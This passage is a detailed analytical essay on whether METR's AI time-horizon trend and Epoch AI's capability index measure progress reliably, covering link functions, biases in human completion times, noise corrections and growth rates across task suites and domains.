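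METR's own results show a similar relationship. Lewis finds that the logarithm of a model's horizon is nearly linear in the share of tasks it passes, and that the horizon doubles with about every 6 additional percentage points. *How to game the METR plot*, an earlier critical post, recovers the exponential trend from each model's overall accuracy, the task lengths and a single fixed steepness for the fitted curves. METR runs every model on the whole suite, so the number of tasks a model passes nearly determines its horizon.

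Lewis concludes that neither graph measures the size of a gain in capability. A graph could do so only if test scores tracked the tested skill almost perfectly and that skill were almost identical to the ability people care about. Much looser links are enough for a ranking. For example, sprinting speed has a true zero, and faster footballers are better, other things being equal, but a player who runs twice as fast is not twice as good at football.

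Lewis compares benchmarks to a funhouse mirror, citing Lizka Vaintrob. A benchmark can stretch one part of the range of ability and compress another, depending on which tasks its designers included. If 60 of 300 mathematics problems need the same trick, a model that learns the trick gains 20 percentage points. On a graph, that jump looks the same as one caused by a broad improvement in mathematics.

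### The link function

In Epoch's model, an S-shaped function σ converts the difference between an AI model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty into a score. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit more capable scores 73%, one two units more capable scores 88%, and one three units more capable scores 95%. Gains of 23, 15 and 7 percentage points therefore count as equal steps in capability.

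Ho and colleagues also tried a link in which scores rise in a straight line between 0% and 100%. On a single benchmark, the gains of 23, 15 and 7 points are equal steps in capability under the S-shaped link but would be shrinking steps under the straight one, so steady progress would become slowing progress. The data don't show which link is right. The S-shaped link had an R² of 0.864 and the straight one 0.868, and the two did about equally well on held-out scores.

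Lewis thinks this choice matters fairly little for the overall trend, and supports this by replacing the ECI with each model's rank, which correlates with it at about 0.97. That correlation gives only limited reassurance about the speed of progress, because in the invented series the chance of passing a 16-minute task correlates with rank at 0.99 even though the yearly gain doubles and later halves.

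His more serious objection is to the assumption that one link function, shifted or stretched, fits every benchmark. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the index would be purely ordinal, because one could replace C with any increasing function of C and adjust the curves to keep every predicted score the same.

Psychometricians have argued for decades over how much the choice of scale matters in human testing. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) cites some who hold that any order-preserving change to the ability scores gives an equally valid model. Others defend statements such as "the odds of a correct answer are twice as high for one student as for another". Epoch's model doesn't support even that kind of statement across benchmarks, because one unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by e^α, and the slope α differs from benchmark to benchmark.

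Epoch AI nevertheless describes the scale as linear, meaning that in theory a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it, though other things people care about need not be linear in the index. In a version of the analysis with older data, Ho and colleagues put GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61. The second jump is about 60% larger than the first, yet many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that jump less noticeable, or that the early data are too sparse to be reliable. Lewis suspects the intervals are only products of the model's assumptions.

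METR's horizons depend much less on the link function than Epoch's estimates do, because METR measures the distance between a 1-hour task and a 2-hour task in time, while Epoch has to infer its distances from the scores. Success curves of different shapes reach 50% success at similar task lengths if they fit the same passes and failures. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* makes this point after trying a different curve and still getting the exponential trend.

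### Whether both series share an artefact in 2024

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster that October. Epoch links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The two measures seem to confirm each other, since both sped up in the same year.

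Lewis suggests that both may have sped up because the tests changed. Benchmark designers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning in 2024, just as developers were training models for that kind of work. He calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. If the index in effect began to measure a different mix of skills that the new models happened to be good at, it would rise faster even if general ability did not improve any faster. He calls the evidence far from conclusive, since steeper benchmarks are also compatible with a correct index.

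In METR's suite, the corresponding change comes at about 25% of all tasks passed, when models have mastered the single-step actions and start to gain on longer HCAST tasks. A long task is partly a chain of short steps, so a small improvement on each step greatly increases the chance of finishing. With ten steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% raises that chance from 11% to 35%. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) used similar reasoning to argue that many apparently sudden jumps in language models' abilities came from all-or-nothing scoring and would look gradual on a smoother measure.

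However, this argument doesn't fully apply to the time horizon. If success on long tasks responds more sharply to ability, a model's score rises faster as the model improves, but the sharper response doesn't change the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It affects the measured horizon only because METR fits one curve to short and long tasks together, so results on short tasks can shift the estimated 50% point away from its true value.

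An example from Lewis suggests how large this distortion could be. Changing Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes shortens its horizon by about 25%, or 0.42 doublings. An increase from 2.1 to 3 doublings a year, roughly the 40% acceleration that Epoch found, adds 1.2 doublings over 16 months. On this rough comparison, the distortion could explain about a third of the acceleration if it affected only the newest models.

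Nguyen and Fithian, however, find that difficulty for AI barely rises as the time a task takes humans increases from 2 to 30 minutes. The best models' horizons passed through most of that range in 2023 and 2024. Progress before October 2024 would therefore look slower if measured by difficulty for AI instead of human time, which would make the later acceleration larger.

The two accelerations also differ in date and size. If METR's log horizon were an exact linear function of the ECI, both would have sped up by the same percentage in the same month, because a linear conversion preserves relative changes in slope. Different sets of models and chance error may explain the differences, but they still leave less agreement between the two accelerations that a shared artefact would need to explain.

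Epoch AI found faster progress on a separate mathematics index but not on WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Lewis counts the WeirdML result in favour of his explanation, because WeirdML is a single test whose make-up didn't change. Epoch's explanation is that developers hadn't focused their training on such restricted conditions, and it notes that only about a year of WeirdML data precedes the reasoning models.

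*CurveShift* (2026) tests whether reasoning models improved more on hard questions than a general rise in ability would predict. It attributes most of the trend to the general rise, but finds an extra gain of about 0.40 logits on hard questions, enough to raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to 60%. That result comes from a benchmark without scaffolds, the software that lets a model act as an agent. On METR's tasks, models and scaffolds improved at the same time, so *CurveShift* can't separate their effects there. The extra gain suggests that part of the change around reasoning models is real and that a single capability number doesn't fully describe it.

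### What a doubling in hours means

A defender of METR can reply that capability already has a good axis, human working time. An hour is a real unit with a true zero, and a 2-hour task takes a person twice as long as a 1-hour task, so the doubling time of the horizon has a definite meaning. Lewis grants that time horizons have a real zero and real multiples, and that METR's finding that small gains in score should count as doublings came from timing people, not from a mere decree.

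He disputes that doubling the hours means doubling the ability. In his view, the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially with how difficult it is for that person, so steady progress in difficulty produces exponentially growing horizons. This is plausible even without psychometrics, because if each step up in complexity combines several tasks from the step below, human time multiplies at every step. On this account, the exponential growth comes mainly from how human task times increase with difficulty, and AI ability may be growing linearly.

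Treating hours as ability also has a strange consequence. METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 293 minutes after its March correction, and for Opus 4.6 it was 719. On this view, the gain of 426 minutes is larger than all the progress AI had made up to Opus 4.5. Adding a constant or changing the unit doesn't help, because neither alters the relative size of the gaps. But the same thing happens with anything that more than doubles, including money in a bank account. This is a reason not to equate hours with ability, but it doesn't suggest that METR has measured the hours badly.

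Usefulness is closer to hours, since employers pay for labour by the hour, but it need not grow in proportion to them. Someone supervising an agent with twice the horizon may have to step in half as often but check about twice as much work each time. Lewis points out that during 2025 and early 2026, horizons rose from about 1 hour to about 5, while the effect of AI on programmers' productivity in METR's studies went from a loss of about 20% to a gain of about 20%, with many caveats.

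Forecasting when the horizon will reach 167 hours doesn't require a scale of ability, because the threshold and the trend are both in hours. The case for extending the line on a logarithmic scale is that past horizons have roughly followed it. Lewis accepts such extrapolations in themselves, but warns that the choice of threshold can hide the hardest step, the claim that something important happens once AI reaches it.

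METR (2026) also calls speculation about the effects of horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because its tasks are self-contained while most human projects of that length require collaboration. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project if it got a manager's usual feedback, or that it could do the whole job alone. METR has no tasks that could be used to distinguish these possibilities.

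## Do inaccurate human completion times change the doubling time?

METR's horizons depend on human completion times that Witkin calls "awful". He argues that METR timed too few people, found them through its own contacts, paid them by the hour and gave them tasks outside their expertise. Most of these faults would make all the times too long by a similar factor, a level shift that doesn't change the doubling time. But he also claims that the times for long tasks are more inflated than those for short ones. If that is true, the true doubling time is longer than the measured one.

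### How METR timed people

HCAST's developers recruited 140 engineers, mainly through METR employees' professional contacts, who made 563 attempts at its tasks. Kwa and colleagues used 286 successful attempts for the 97 HCAST tasks in their suite, or about three per task. Witkin considers it unscientific to generalise from so few people in one social network to all software engineers.

Estimating a task's length from a few human attempts, or from a researcher's judgment, can produce a large error for that task, but the error is small compared with the factor of 10,000 that task lengths span. For its March 2026 review, METR compared successful attempts at the same task and estimated that 80% of them fall within about a factor of 3 of the task's true length. On that estimate, 80% of averages over three attempts fall within a factor of 1.8. Where METR has no successful attempt, it uses a researcher's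 estimate, and about 80% of those fall within a factor of 4.

Witkin wrote in the comments at Transformer, the news site that published his essay in January 2026, that the noise makes it impossible to tell how fast AI is improving, so the graph should not change anyone's view at all. Random error of this size doesn't justify that conclusion, because the slope is estimated from many tasks and many models. A bias shared by everyone METR timed would be more serious, and comparing their times with one another cannot reveal it.

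Witkin thinks the pay scheme caused such a bias. Participants earned $50 to $100 an hour. Those who succeeded got a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time that all participants spent on the task, and the fastest person got a further bonus of their full rate times that average. On a task that took four hours on average, someone earning $80 an hour would get an extra $160 for succeeding and another $320 for coming first. Each additional hour of work would also earn them $80, so Witkin reasons that anyone unlikely to come first should go slowly.

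This reasoning holds only for someone with no other work to go to. A person who finishes early can start the next task at the same hourly rate, with a new chance of a bonus. Kwa and colleagues say the scheme instead encouraged people to guess quickly or give up so that they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

The complaint about expertise is better supported. HCAST's developers acknowledge that participants had little or no prior experience with the tasks, some of which were only loosely related to their field. In the 50 recordings that METR staff watched, people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things such as how to forward a network port. Witkin also cites METR's test on problems from its own code, in which the staff who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. He argues that if a contractor needs five hours for a task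 and a better-qualified engineer needs one, calling it a five-hour task exaggerates how much engineering labour an AI can replace.

That gap probably doesn't carry over to METR's suite. The contractors struggled because they didn't know the tools and techniques in the code, whereas METR designed its tasks to need little such background. The contractors' times also predicted the models' results better than the staff's times did. For example, adding simple comments to ten files took staff less than five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and the models failed it in about 30 attempts. Staff time may still be the better measure of the labour an AI could save.

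### Times that are all too long

If hourly pay and unfamiliar work made everyone slower by the same factor on every task, the growth rate would not change, even if that factor were 18. But METR did not time every task in the same way. Its own staff, who had relevant expertise, did the single-step actions of 1 to 30 seconds, while outside contractors did the HCAST tasks. Witkin's complaints about pay and expertise apply only to the contractors. (They don't affect RE-Bench times either, since participants there worked for a fixed eight hours and METR rates every task at eight hours.)

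If the contractors' times are all five times too long and the staff's are right, GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds is correct, but o3's should be 22 minutes instead of 110. The number of doublings between the two models then falls from 11.7 to 9.4. Judging by these two models alone, a measured doubling time of 7 months should be about 8.7 months. So even if the contractors' times are all wrong by the same factor, the usual reply to Witkin, that all the times are wrong in the same way, does not fully defend the trend since 2019.

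A constant error in the contractors' times can't explain the rapid growth since 2023, because the frontier models of that period all have horizons in the range that contractors timed. Kwa and colleagues also fitted the trend since 2023 without the single-step actions and got a doubling time of 172 days. This is shorter than their 207 days for the whole period, but the difference is within the margin of error.

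### Times that are more inflated for long tasks

Witkin's stronger claim is that timing a larger and properly random sample of people would make the growth curve "much shallower" and the doubling time longer. He thinks METR's pool contains too few specialists and too many experienced engineers working outside their field. Specialists have little room to be faster on very short tasks, he argues, but they might finish a "long" task in much less time. In his view, the new sample would therefore compress the range of task lengths.

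He doesn't put a number on this, but the effect can be calculated for an assumed error. Suppose the times are correct for the shortest tasks and five times too long for the longest, with the inflation growing by the same factor at each doubling of task length. Correcting the times would remove log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 doublings from the range of task lengths, and the doubling time would lengthen by the same factor as the number of doublings shrinks.

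The answer depends on how wide a range the inflation is spread across.

| Range of recorded task lengths | Recorded doublings | True doublings | True doubling time (months) | Inflation of the longest tasks needed for a true doubling time of 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute to 8 hours | 8.9 | 6.6 | 9.5 | 22 times |
| 1 minute to 30 hours | 10.8 | 8.5 | 8.9 | 42 times |
| A factor of 10,000 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 100 times |

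A fivefold distortion lowers the growth rate by only 17% to 26%, but that still matters for a forecast. Starting from a true horizon of 1 hour, reaching 167 hours takes about a year and a half longer if the horizon doubles every 9.5 months instead of every 7. For the true doubling time to be twice the measured one, completion times for the longest tasks would have to be inflated more than any of METR's own comparisons suggest.

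### Which tasks are more inflated?

In those comparisons, on both the problems from METR's own code and SWE-bench Verified, the contractors' lack of familiarity inflated the times for short tasks by a much larger factor than the times for long ones. If METR's suite has the same bias, horizons measured by how long a well-prepared engineer would take are growing faster than METR's chart shows.

Each comparison covers only a handful of problems, and both concern familiarity with a particular body of code. Witkin, however, is referring to specialist knowledge, which might well save more time on long tasks. For example, a security expert who recognises a weakness at once could skip hours of searching.

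Kwa and colleagues ran a test that addresses Witkin's claim somewhat more directly. They kept only tasks with at least two successful attempts and recalculated the trend using the fastest time on each task, then the slowest. They also tried using only the participants whose ability they were most confident in. They report that their results largely held under these and other changes. But the fastest of two or three people from the same pool may not be a specialist, so this is only indirect evidence against Witkin's claim.

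Another bias makes the recorded times of long tasks too short. METR counts only successful attempts, and on the longer tasks often fewer than half of the participants succeed, so people who would have needed much longer tend to be left out of the average. Few attempts are left out for the single-step actions, where 236 of 249 succeeded.

In the extreme case, half the people who attempt a long task fail, and they are the slower half. Given METR's estimate of how much completion times vary between people, the recorded time would then be just over half the true time. If this error grew smoothly from zero for 1-minute tasks to its full size for 30-hour tasks, a measured doubling time of 7 months would mean a true one of about 6.5 months. The actual effect is probably smaller, because many participants failed for reasons unrelated to speed, such as boredom or an interruption. Still, Kwa and colleagues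 consider this a reason they may be underestimating the pace of progress.

The two known biases that METR has some data on would shorten the doubling time, so not all the known biases lengthen it. Witkin's stronger claim is possible, but he offers only a plausible mechanism for it and no measurement.

### Long tasks without measured times

In his January 2026 post for METR, Kwa makes two defences, that random noise has little effect and that the tasks vary widely in length. Both are sound for the trend since 2019. Tom Cunningham's objection is about the 2025 speed-up, which covers a much shorter period, and about the longer tasks, for which METR mostly has only researchers' estimates.

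According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite have human completion times that were estimated by an expert rather than measured. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more that METR counted in January 2026, 26 have estimated times.

During 2025, horizons rose from about 1 hour to about 5 hours, or 2.3 doublings. If the estimated human times for 5-hour tasks are 1.5 times too high and the times for 1-hour tasks are right, true growth over that period was a quarter slower than measured. If the 5-hour estimates are instead 1.5 times too low, true growth was a quarter faster. Over the 11.7 doublings between GPT-2 and o3, the same error changes the growth rate by only 5%.

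METR cannot easily rule out an error of that size. It checked its researchers' estimates on tasks that also had successful timed attempts. A task has no measured time if nobody tried it or nobody succeeded, so this check did not cover the tasks that everyone who tried had failed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that their times for long tasks are too short because they omit failed attempts, but that reason doesn't apply to tasks whose length a researcher estimated.

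One remedy is to refit the trend using only tasks with measured times. *Think Fast* (2026) did this for a different time horizon, based on problems that models solve without first writing out their reasoning. The doubling time stayed about the same, as it did under other assumptions about the noise in the time estimates. That is encouraging for the general method, but it can't show whether METR's estimates for its long tasks are biased. METR also couldn't learn much about its longest tasks by refitting its own trend this way, because only five of them would remain.

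Some evidence suggests that METR's tasks with measured human times differ from those with estimated times. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, used repeated attempts at METR's tasks to study whether an AI becomes more likely to fail as a task goes on. The results for the 228-task suite depended on which kind of time the tasks had. Measurement error and differences in the tasks themselves are both possible causes, but Zhao could not tell which was responsible.

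### Random error near the end of the task suite

Random error in the human times had little effect in the original study, but by 2026 it had become a problem for the strongest models. This error makes a model's success curve too shallow. If the model's horizon lies in the middle of the suite's task lengths, the curve pivots around its 50% point and the horizon hardly moves. But if the model passes most of the long tasks, its 50% point is near the end of the data, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which makes the estimated horizon too long.

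METR also expects the recorded times for most of its longest tasks to be too high. A task can have one of the longest times in the suite because it really takes that long, or because the people METR timed happened to be slow.

METR can't remove the noise from its data, but it can add more and observe what happens. This is the idea behind simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, which METR applied in its March 2026 review:

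1. METR estimated how noisy the existing times are. It used a standard deviation of 0.78/√n in the natural logarithm for a task with n successful attempts, and 1.05 for a task with only an estimate. It treated the single-step actions as free of noise.
2. It multiplied the task times by random factors whose variance, on the logarithmic scale, was λ times that of the existing noise. With λ = 1, the total variance is twice the original.
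3. For each value of λ it made 200 noisy versions of the data and refitted the success curves.
4. It fitted the equation (horizon with added noise) / (original horizon) = exp(bλ) to the results, where b measures how strongly a model's horizon responds to noise.
5. It extended this curve back to λ = −1, where the added noise would cancel the existing noise. The corrected horizon is the original one times exp(−b).

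The correction did not substantially change the 50% horizon for models before Claude Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6, it cut the horizon by 36%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. That corresponds to b = 0.45, so doubling the variance of the noise lengthens the horizon by 57% on the fitted curve.

The correction is very uncertain. When METR added as much noise as it thought the data already contained, the effect on Opus 4.6 ranged from nothing to a 150% increase. METR could not rule out any true correction between 0 and 60%. The correction also depends on the success curve. When METR gave all models' curves the same steepness, noise could no longer flatten the curve for Opus 4.6 without flattening the others, and the correction was only 6%. But this version started from a shorter horizon, and its corrected horizon of 7 hours 51 minutes was close to the other corrected figure.

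Zhao raises a separate doubt, that SIMEX may assume the wrong kind of noise. SIMEX assumes that recorded times scatter around the true length, as they do when METR times a few people who happen to be fast or slow. With researchers' estimates, the true lengths may instead scatter around the recorded time. If researchers label a group of tasks "10 hours" and the true lengths scatter evenly around 10 hours, the label is right on average. Statisticians call this Berkson error. Adding noise makes the SIMEX curve rise in this case too, so researchers can't tell from the rise which kind of error is present. If it is Berkson error, extending the curve backwards corrects too much.

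In Zhao's example, where the noise was about as large as METR's, the excess was 5.5% to 9.9%. Those percentages apply to the quantity Zhao was estimating, not to the time horizon. But most of METR's longest tasks have only estimated completion times, so the 36% cut may well be too large.

METR also tried a simpler check, counting every task longer than 8 hours as exactly 8 hours. This shortened the horizons of recent models by 10–15% and changed those of older models less. Some models still had horizons above 8 hours, which METR takes as a sign that wildly exaggerated task lengths don't explain the long horizons. The check is fairly weak. With the cap, no task is longer than 8 hours, so any horizon above that comes from extending the success curve beyond the data. The cap also doesn't correct overestimates below 8 hours, such as a 2-hour task recorded as 6 hours.

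### The effect on the recent growth rate

Random error in task lengths inflates the horizons of models whose horizons are close to the suite's longest tasks. Those are the newest models, so here the error skews the trend rather than just adding noise, as it usually would. Suppose that 12 models spread evenly over two years have a measured doubling time of 4 months. The table shows the doubling time after shortening the horizons of either the newest model or the four newest.

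| Cut in the horizon | Newest model only (months) | Four newest models (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 15% (upper end of the effect of the 8-hour cap) | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| 36% (SIMEX for Opus 4.6) | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| 60% (largest cut METR could not rule out) | 4.4 | 5.5 |

METR's review covered four models from Opus 4.5 onwards, and Opus 4.6 was closest to the end of the suite. The realistic effect of a 36% correction to Opus 4.6 is therefore probably between the two columns. It would slow recent growth by up to about 13%, leaving it much faster than one doubling every 7 months. The effect on the trend since 2019 is smaller still. With 12 models spread evenly over six years, cutting the newest model's horizon by 36% lengthens a 7-month doubling time to 7.2 months.

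The correction matters much more to anyone who judges the pace of progress from the last two models. METR's horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, a gain of 1.3 doublings. If Opus 4.5 needs no correction and Opus 4.6 needs the full 36%, the gain is only half as large.

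## Is the growth rate the same on other tasks?

Even if METR had measured human times perfectly, critics could still object that it timed people on the wrong work. Kwa and colleagues themselves list the main ways METR's tasks differ from ordinary work: a program scores every task, no task involves dealing with other people or AI agents, one mistake rarely ruins an attempt, and little in the environment changes unless the AI changes it. These differences affect the growth rate only if the gap between AI performance on METR's tasks and on ordinary work widens or narrows as models improve.

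### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues looked for such a gap in their own suite. They listed 16 "messiness" factors that tend to make real work harder than a benchmark, such as a limited resource, a changing environment, mistakes that can't be undone, or no way to check an answer before submitting it. Two contractors and a researcher marked which factors each HCAST and RE-Bench task had, and a task's messiness score is the number of factors it has. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

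Models did worse on messier tasks than expected from the tasks' length. On HCAST, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. On a success curve with a steepness of 1, a fall from 50% to 42% corresponds to a 28% shorter horizon. If the same penalty applied to tasks messier than any in METR's suite, the horizon would be 7 to 48 times shorter on a task as messy as writing a research paper, which scores 6 to 12 points above the average. At a doubling time of 7 months, AI would reach a given horizon on such work 20 to 39 months later than on tasks of average messiness.

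Success rates on messier and cleaner tasks looked much more alike in trend than in level. On tasks of under an hour, they rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau in the messier group. But equal gains in percentage points can imply different growth rates in the time horizon. If models went from 30% to 70% on the cleaner tasks and from 5% to 45% on the messier ones, then with a steepness of 1 the horizon would have grown 5-fold on the cleaner tasks and 16-fold on the messier ones. The result is evidence against slower growth on messy tasks, but it doesn't establish that the rates are equal.

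It is also weak evidence, because there are only 104 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and the messier ones tend to be long. Suppose the messy and clean groups each had 25 tasks of under an hour, and newer models passed 10 tasks in each group that older models had failed. The difference between the two groups' gains would have a 95% margin of error of about 27 percentage points. A test of that size could easily fail to detect that models were improving half as fast on messy tasks as on clean ones.

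The score may not mean the same thing for every generation of models either. Kwa and colleagues chose the factors partly because AI at the time seemed to struggle with them, and they expect adjustments based on the score to work less well for much older or newer models. In one experiment, they made a file-search task messier by scrambling the file names. People's average time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that phrase, failed to find it and guessed. The new instructions left the phrase out, so o1 searched more widely.

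Even if each point of messiness always has the same effect, growth could be slower on real work if long projects are messier than short ones. Suppose that, with each doubling in length, real work gains half a point more messiness than METR's tasks do. Each point shortens the horizon by 0.47 doublings at the rate above, so when METR's horizon doubles, the horizon on real work would grow by only 0.81 of a doubling. A doubling time of 7 months would then become 8.6. The half point is invented, and METR has no tasks of several weeks from which to measure it.

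### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, which uses problems from real software projects, provides another check on the growth rate found on METR's own tasks. The doubling time there is about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's suite for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because annotators underestimated how long the short problems take.

The six problems that METR timed can be used to estimate roughly how much this explains. They came from two categories that are 4.9 doublings apart in annotated time but only 2 in measured time. If the error changes smoothly with length, correcting it multiplies the doubling time by 4.9/2, from 70 days to about 173. That is close to the 155 days for the same models on METR's tasks, so the timing error could account for the entire difference.

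That close agreement is partly luck. The four short problems took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, and shifting their average by one standard error in either direction gives doubling times from about 125 to 280 days. The SWE-bench Verified results are therefore compatible with growth somewhat faster or much slower than on METR's suite. They also count every solution that passes the tests, whether or not the projects' maintainers would accept it.

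### Other domains

In July 2025 METR extended its method to nine domains, using existing benchmarks with some data on human performance. The domains included science questions, mathematics contests, questions about videos, self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. In several intellectual domains the horizon doubled every 2 to 6 months. METR says the domains show similar exponential trends but differ in their absolute horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

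The length of the horizons differed greatly between kinds of task. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, which Kwa, writing for METR, attributes to weaknesses such as poor perception. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay on why AI has not yet automated short tasks, reports that on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, people needed a median of about 112 seconds and succeeded at about 73% of the tasks, while the best systems of the time succeeded at a little over 40%. The same essay notes that AI can quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read.

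A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If computer use and software both double every 4 months, computer use trails by about two years, and at 7 months per doubling it trails by three to four years. Forecasters who apply METR's trend to office work need to add this delay even if they are right about the growth rate.

The study found exponential growth in many domains, but it doesn't show that the growth rate is the same in all of them. A horizon that doubles every 2 months grows 64-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 6 months grows 4-fold. Going from 1 hour to 167 hours would take about 15 months at the faster rate and 44 months at the slower one. An early version of the comparison had an even wider spread, with a 50-fold gain in one year on mathematics contests and a 6-fold gain in three years for Tesla's self-driving, or doubling times of about 2 and 14 months.

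Some of the spread may come from how task lengths were calculated. For questions from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, Kwa divided the average human time by the share of people who answered correctly. Suppose an easy question takes 3 minutes and 75% of people solve it, while a hard one takes 12 minutes and 25% solve it. The adjusted lengths are 4 and 48 minutes, so the gap between the questions grows from 2 doublings to 3.6, and models that cross it seem to improve 1.8 times as fast. METR ignores failed attempts when calculating task lengths for its own suite, so lengths on the two benchmarks aren't fully comparable.

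How much harder tasks get for AI as they take humans longer can also differ between domains. Nguyen and Fithian found that on METR's tasks, difficulty for AI barely rises as human time goes from 2 to 30 minutes, and time horizons grow fastest across a range like this. If the range falls elsewhere in another domain, horizons in the two domains will grow at different rates over the same years, even if the models' underlying ability grows equally in both.

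On some tasks, a horizon is barely meaningful. Models did about as well on questions about long videos as on questions about short ones, so there was no clear length at which success fell to 50%. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly track the hours an engineer would need, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why there was no correlation.

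The choice of benchmarks may favour fast growth too. Kwa says that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't yet do but may be able to do in a year or two. Developers are less likely to make a benchmark for work on which AI makes no progress for a decade, and if models never pass any of that work, there is no doubling time to fit. The nine domains are therefore a poor sample for estimating the growth rate on work in general.

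A commenter at Transformer cited the study as evidence that the exponential trend extends beyond software, at least on some definitions. Witkin replied that the other benchmarks share METR's faults. He said that annotators guessed many of the task times, the tasks are no more realistic than METR's, and AI companies are "aggressively fine-tuning for all of them". He concluded that the errors are too closely correlated for the other benchmarks to confirm METR's result.

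He is right that these are not independent checks. But guessed times and unrealistic tasks may affect only the level of the horizons, not their growth rate. Heavy training on benchmarks is the more serious criticism, because it could make newer models' horizons too long in every domain at once, and comparing benchmarks can't detect inflation that they share.

### The same models on a new suite

The tasks, the timing method and often the models differ between domains. METR's move to a larger task suite in January 2026 was a cleaner test, because *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives horizons for the same models on both suites. About two-thirds of the tasks in the new suite came from the old one.

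| Model | First suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +0.1 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +0.1 |

The change was not a level shift. The older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, so the growth rate increased:

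| Models released | Doubling time on the first suite (days) | Doubling time on the new suite (days) | Change in growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 197 | Almost none |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 | +26% |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | +23% |

The covariance formula accounts for the rise since 2023 fairly well. A line fitted to the seven changes in the first table, by release date, has a slope of 0.55 doublings a year, close to the 0.58 increase in the growth rate. The small difference is unsurprising because METR fitted the two trends to slightly different sets of models.

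Opus 4.5's horizon rose by 11%, which means the trend would reach a given horizon only about three weeks sooner. Cutting the doubling time from 165 days to 131 reduces the time the horizon takes to grow from 1 hour to 167 hours by over eight months.

METR reused the old horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which limits how far the slope can move, so the unchanged rate since 2019 offers only limited reassurance. METR also found that a straight line fits the combined series slightly less well than it fit the old one.

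METR changed the software that runs the evaluations at the same time. On the old tasks alone, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes with the new software, and Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270 minutes. This increased the number of doublings between them from 5.0 to 5.5. Some of this is random variation between runs, and each of three models tested on the new tasks had nearly the same horizon with the old software as with the new. METR attributes most of the change in horizons to the new tasks and to chance.

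The new doubling time since 2023 is just inside the old suite's 95% confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But METR points out that this interval applies to an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites overlap heavily. It thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, with a slightly different trend. All of them came from HCAST, so even changing tasks within one collection altered the recent growth rate by about a quarter.

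### Without the shortest tasks

The growth rate since 2019 also depends on the choice to include the single-step actions. Kwa and colleagues first fitted a trend to nine models from 2023 and 2024, using only HCAST and RE-Bench, and found a doubling time of about six months. Only two of the models were from 2023, though, and the 2024 models alone gave about three months. The researchers then wrote the single-step actions to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and extend the trend backwards.

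The short tasks provided a modest test of the trend, because their writers had not seen any AI attempt them and so couldn't pick tasks to match the earlier line. The later fit without short tasks gives a doubling time of 172 days, and the full series gives 207 days. Over the four years from 2019 to 2023, that is a difference of 1.4 doublings, or a factor of 2.7, which is small given that horizons grew more than a hundredfold.

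Kwa says the error bars are "super wide" without the short, single-step tasks, and he considers those tasks worse than some easy benchmarks outside software. He argues that GPT-2's exact horizon hardly matters, but this addresses an error in one old model better than a mismatch between single-step tasks and HCAST. GPT-3.5 passed 95% of the single-step tasks but only 1% of HCAST, so its horizon falls between the two, where METR has few tasks. If a minute of single-step work is easier for AI than a minute of HCAST work, all the oldest horizons are too long and the true growth rate since 2019 is higher than METR's estimate.

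### Cyber tasks

Two later series apply time horizons to hacking and other security work. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used METR's method with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a separate series starting in late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a doubling time of 4.7 months, estimated in February 2026.

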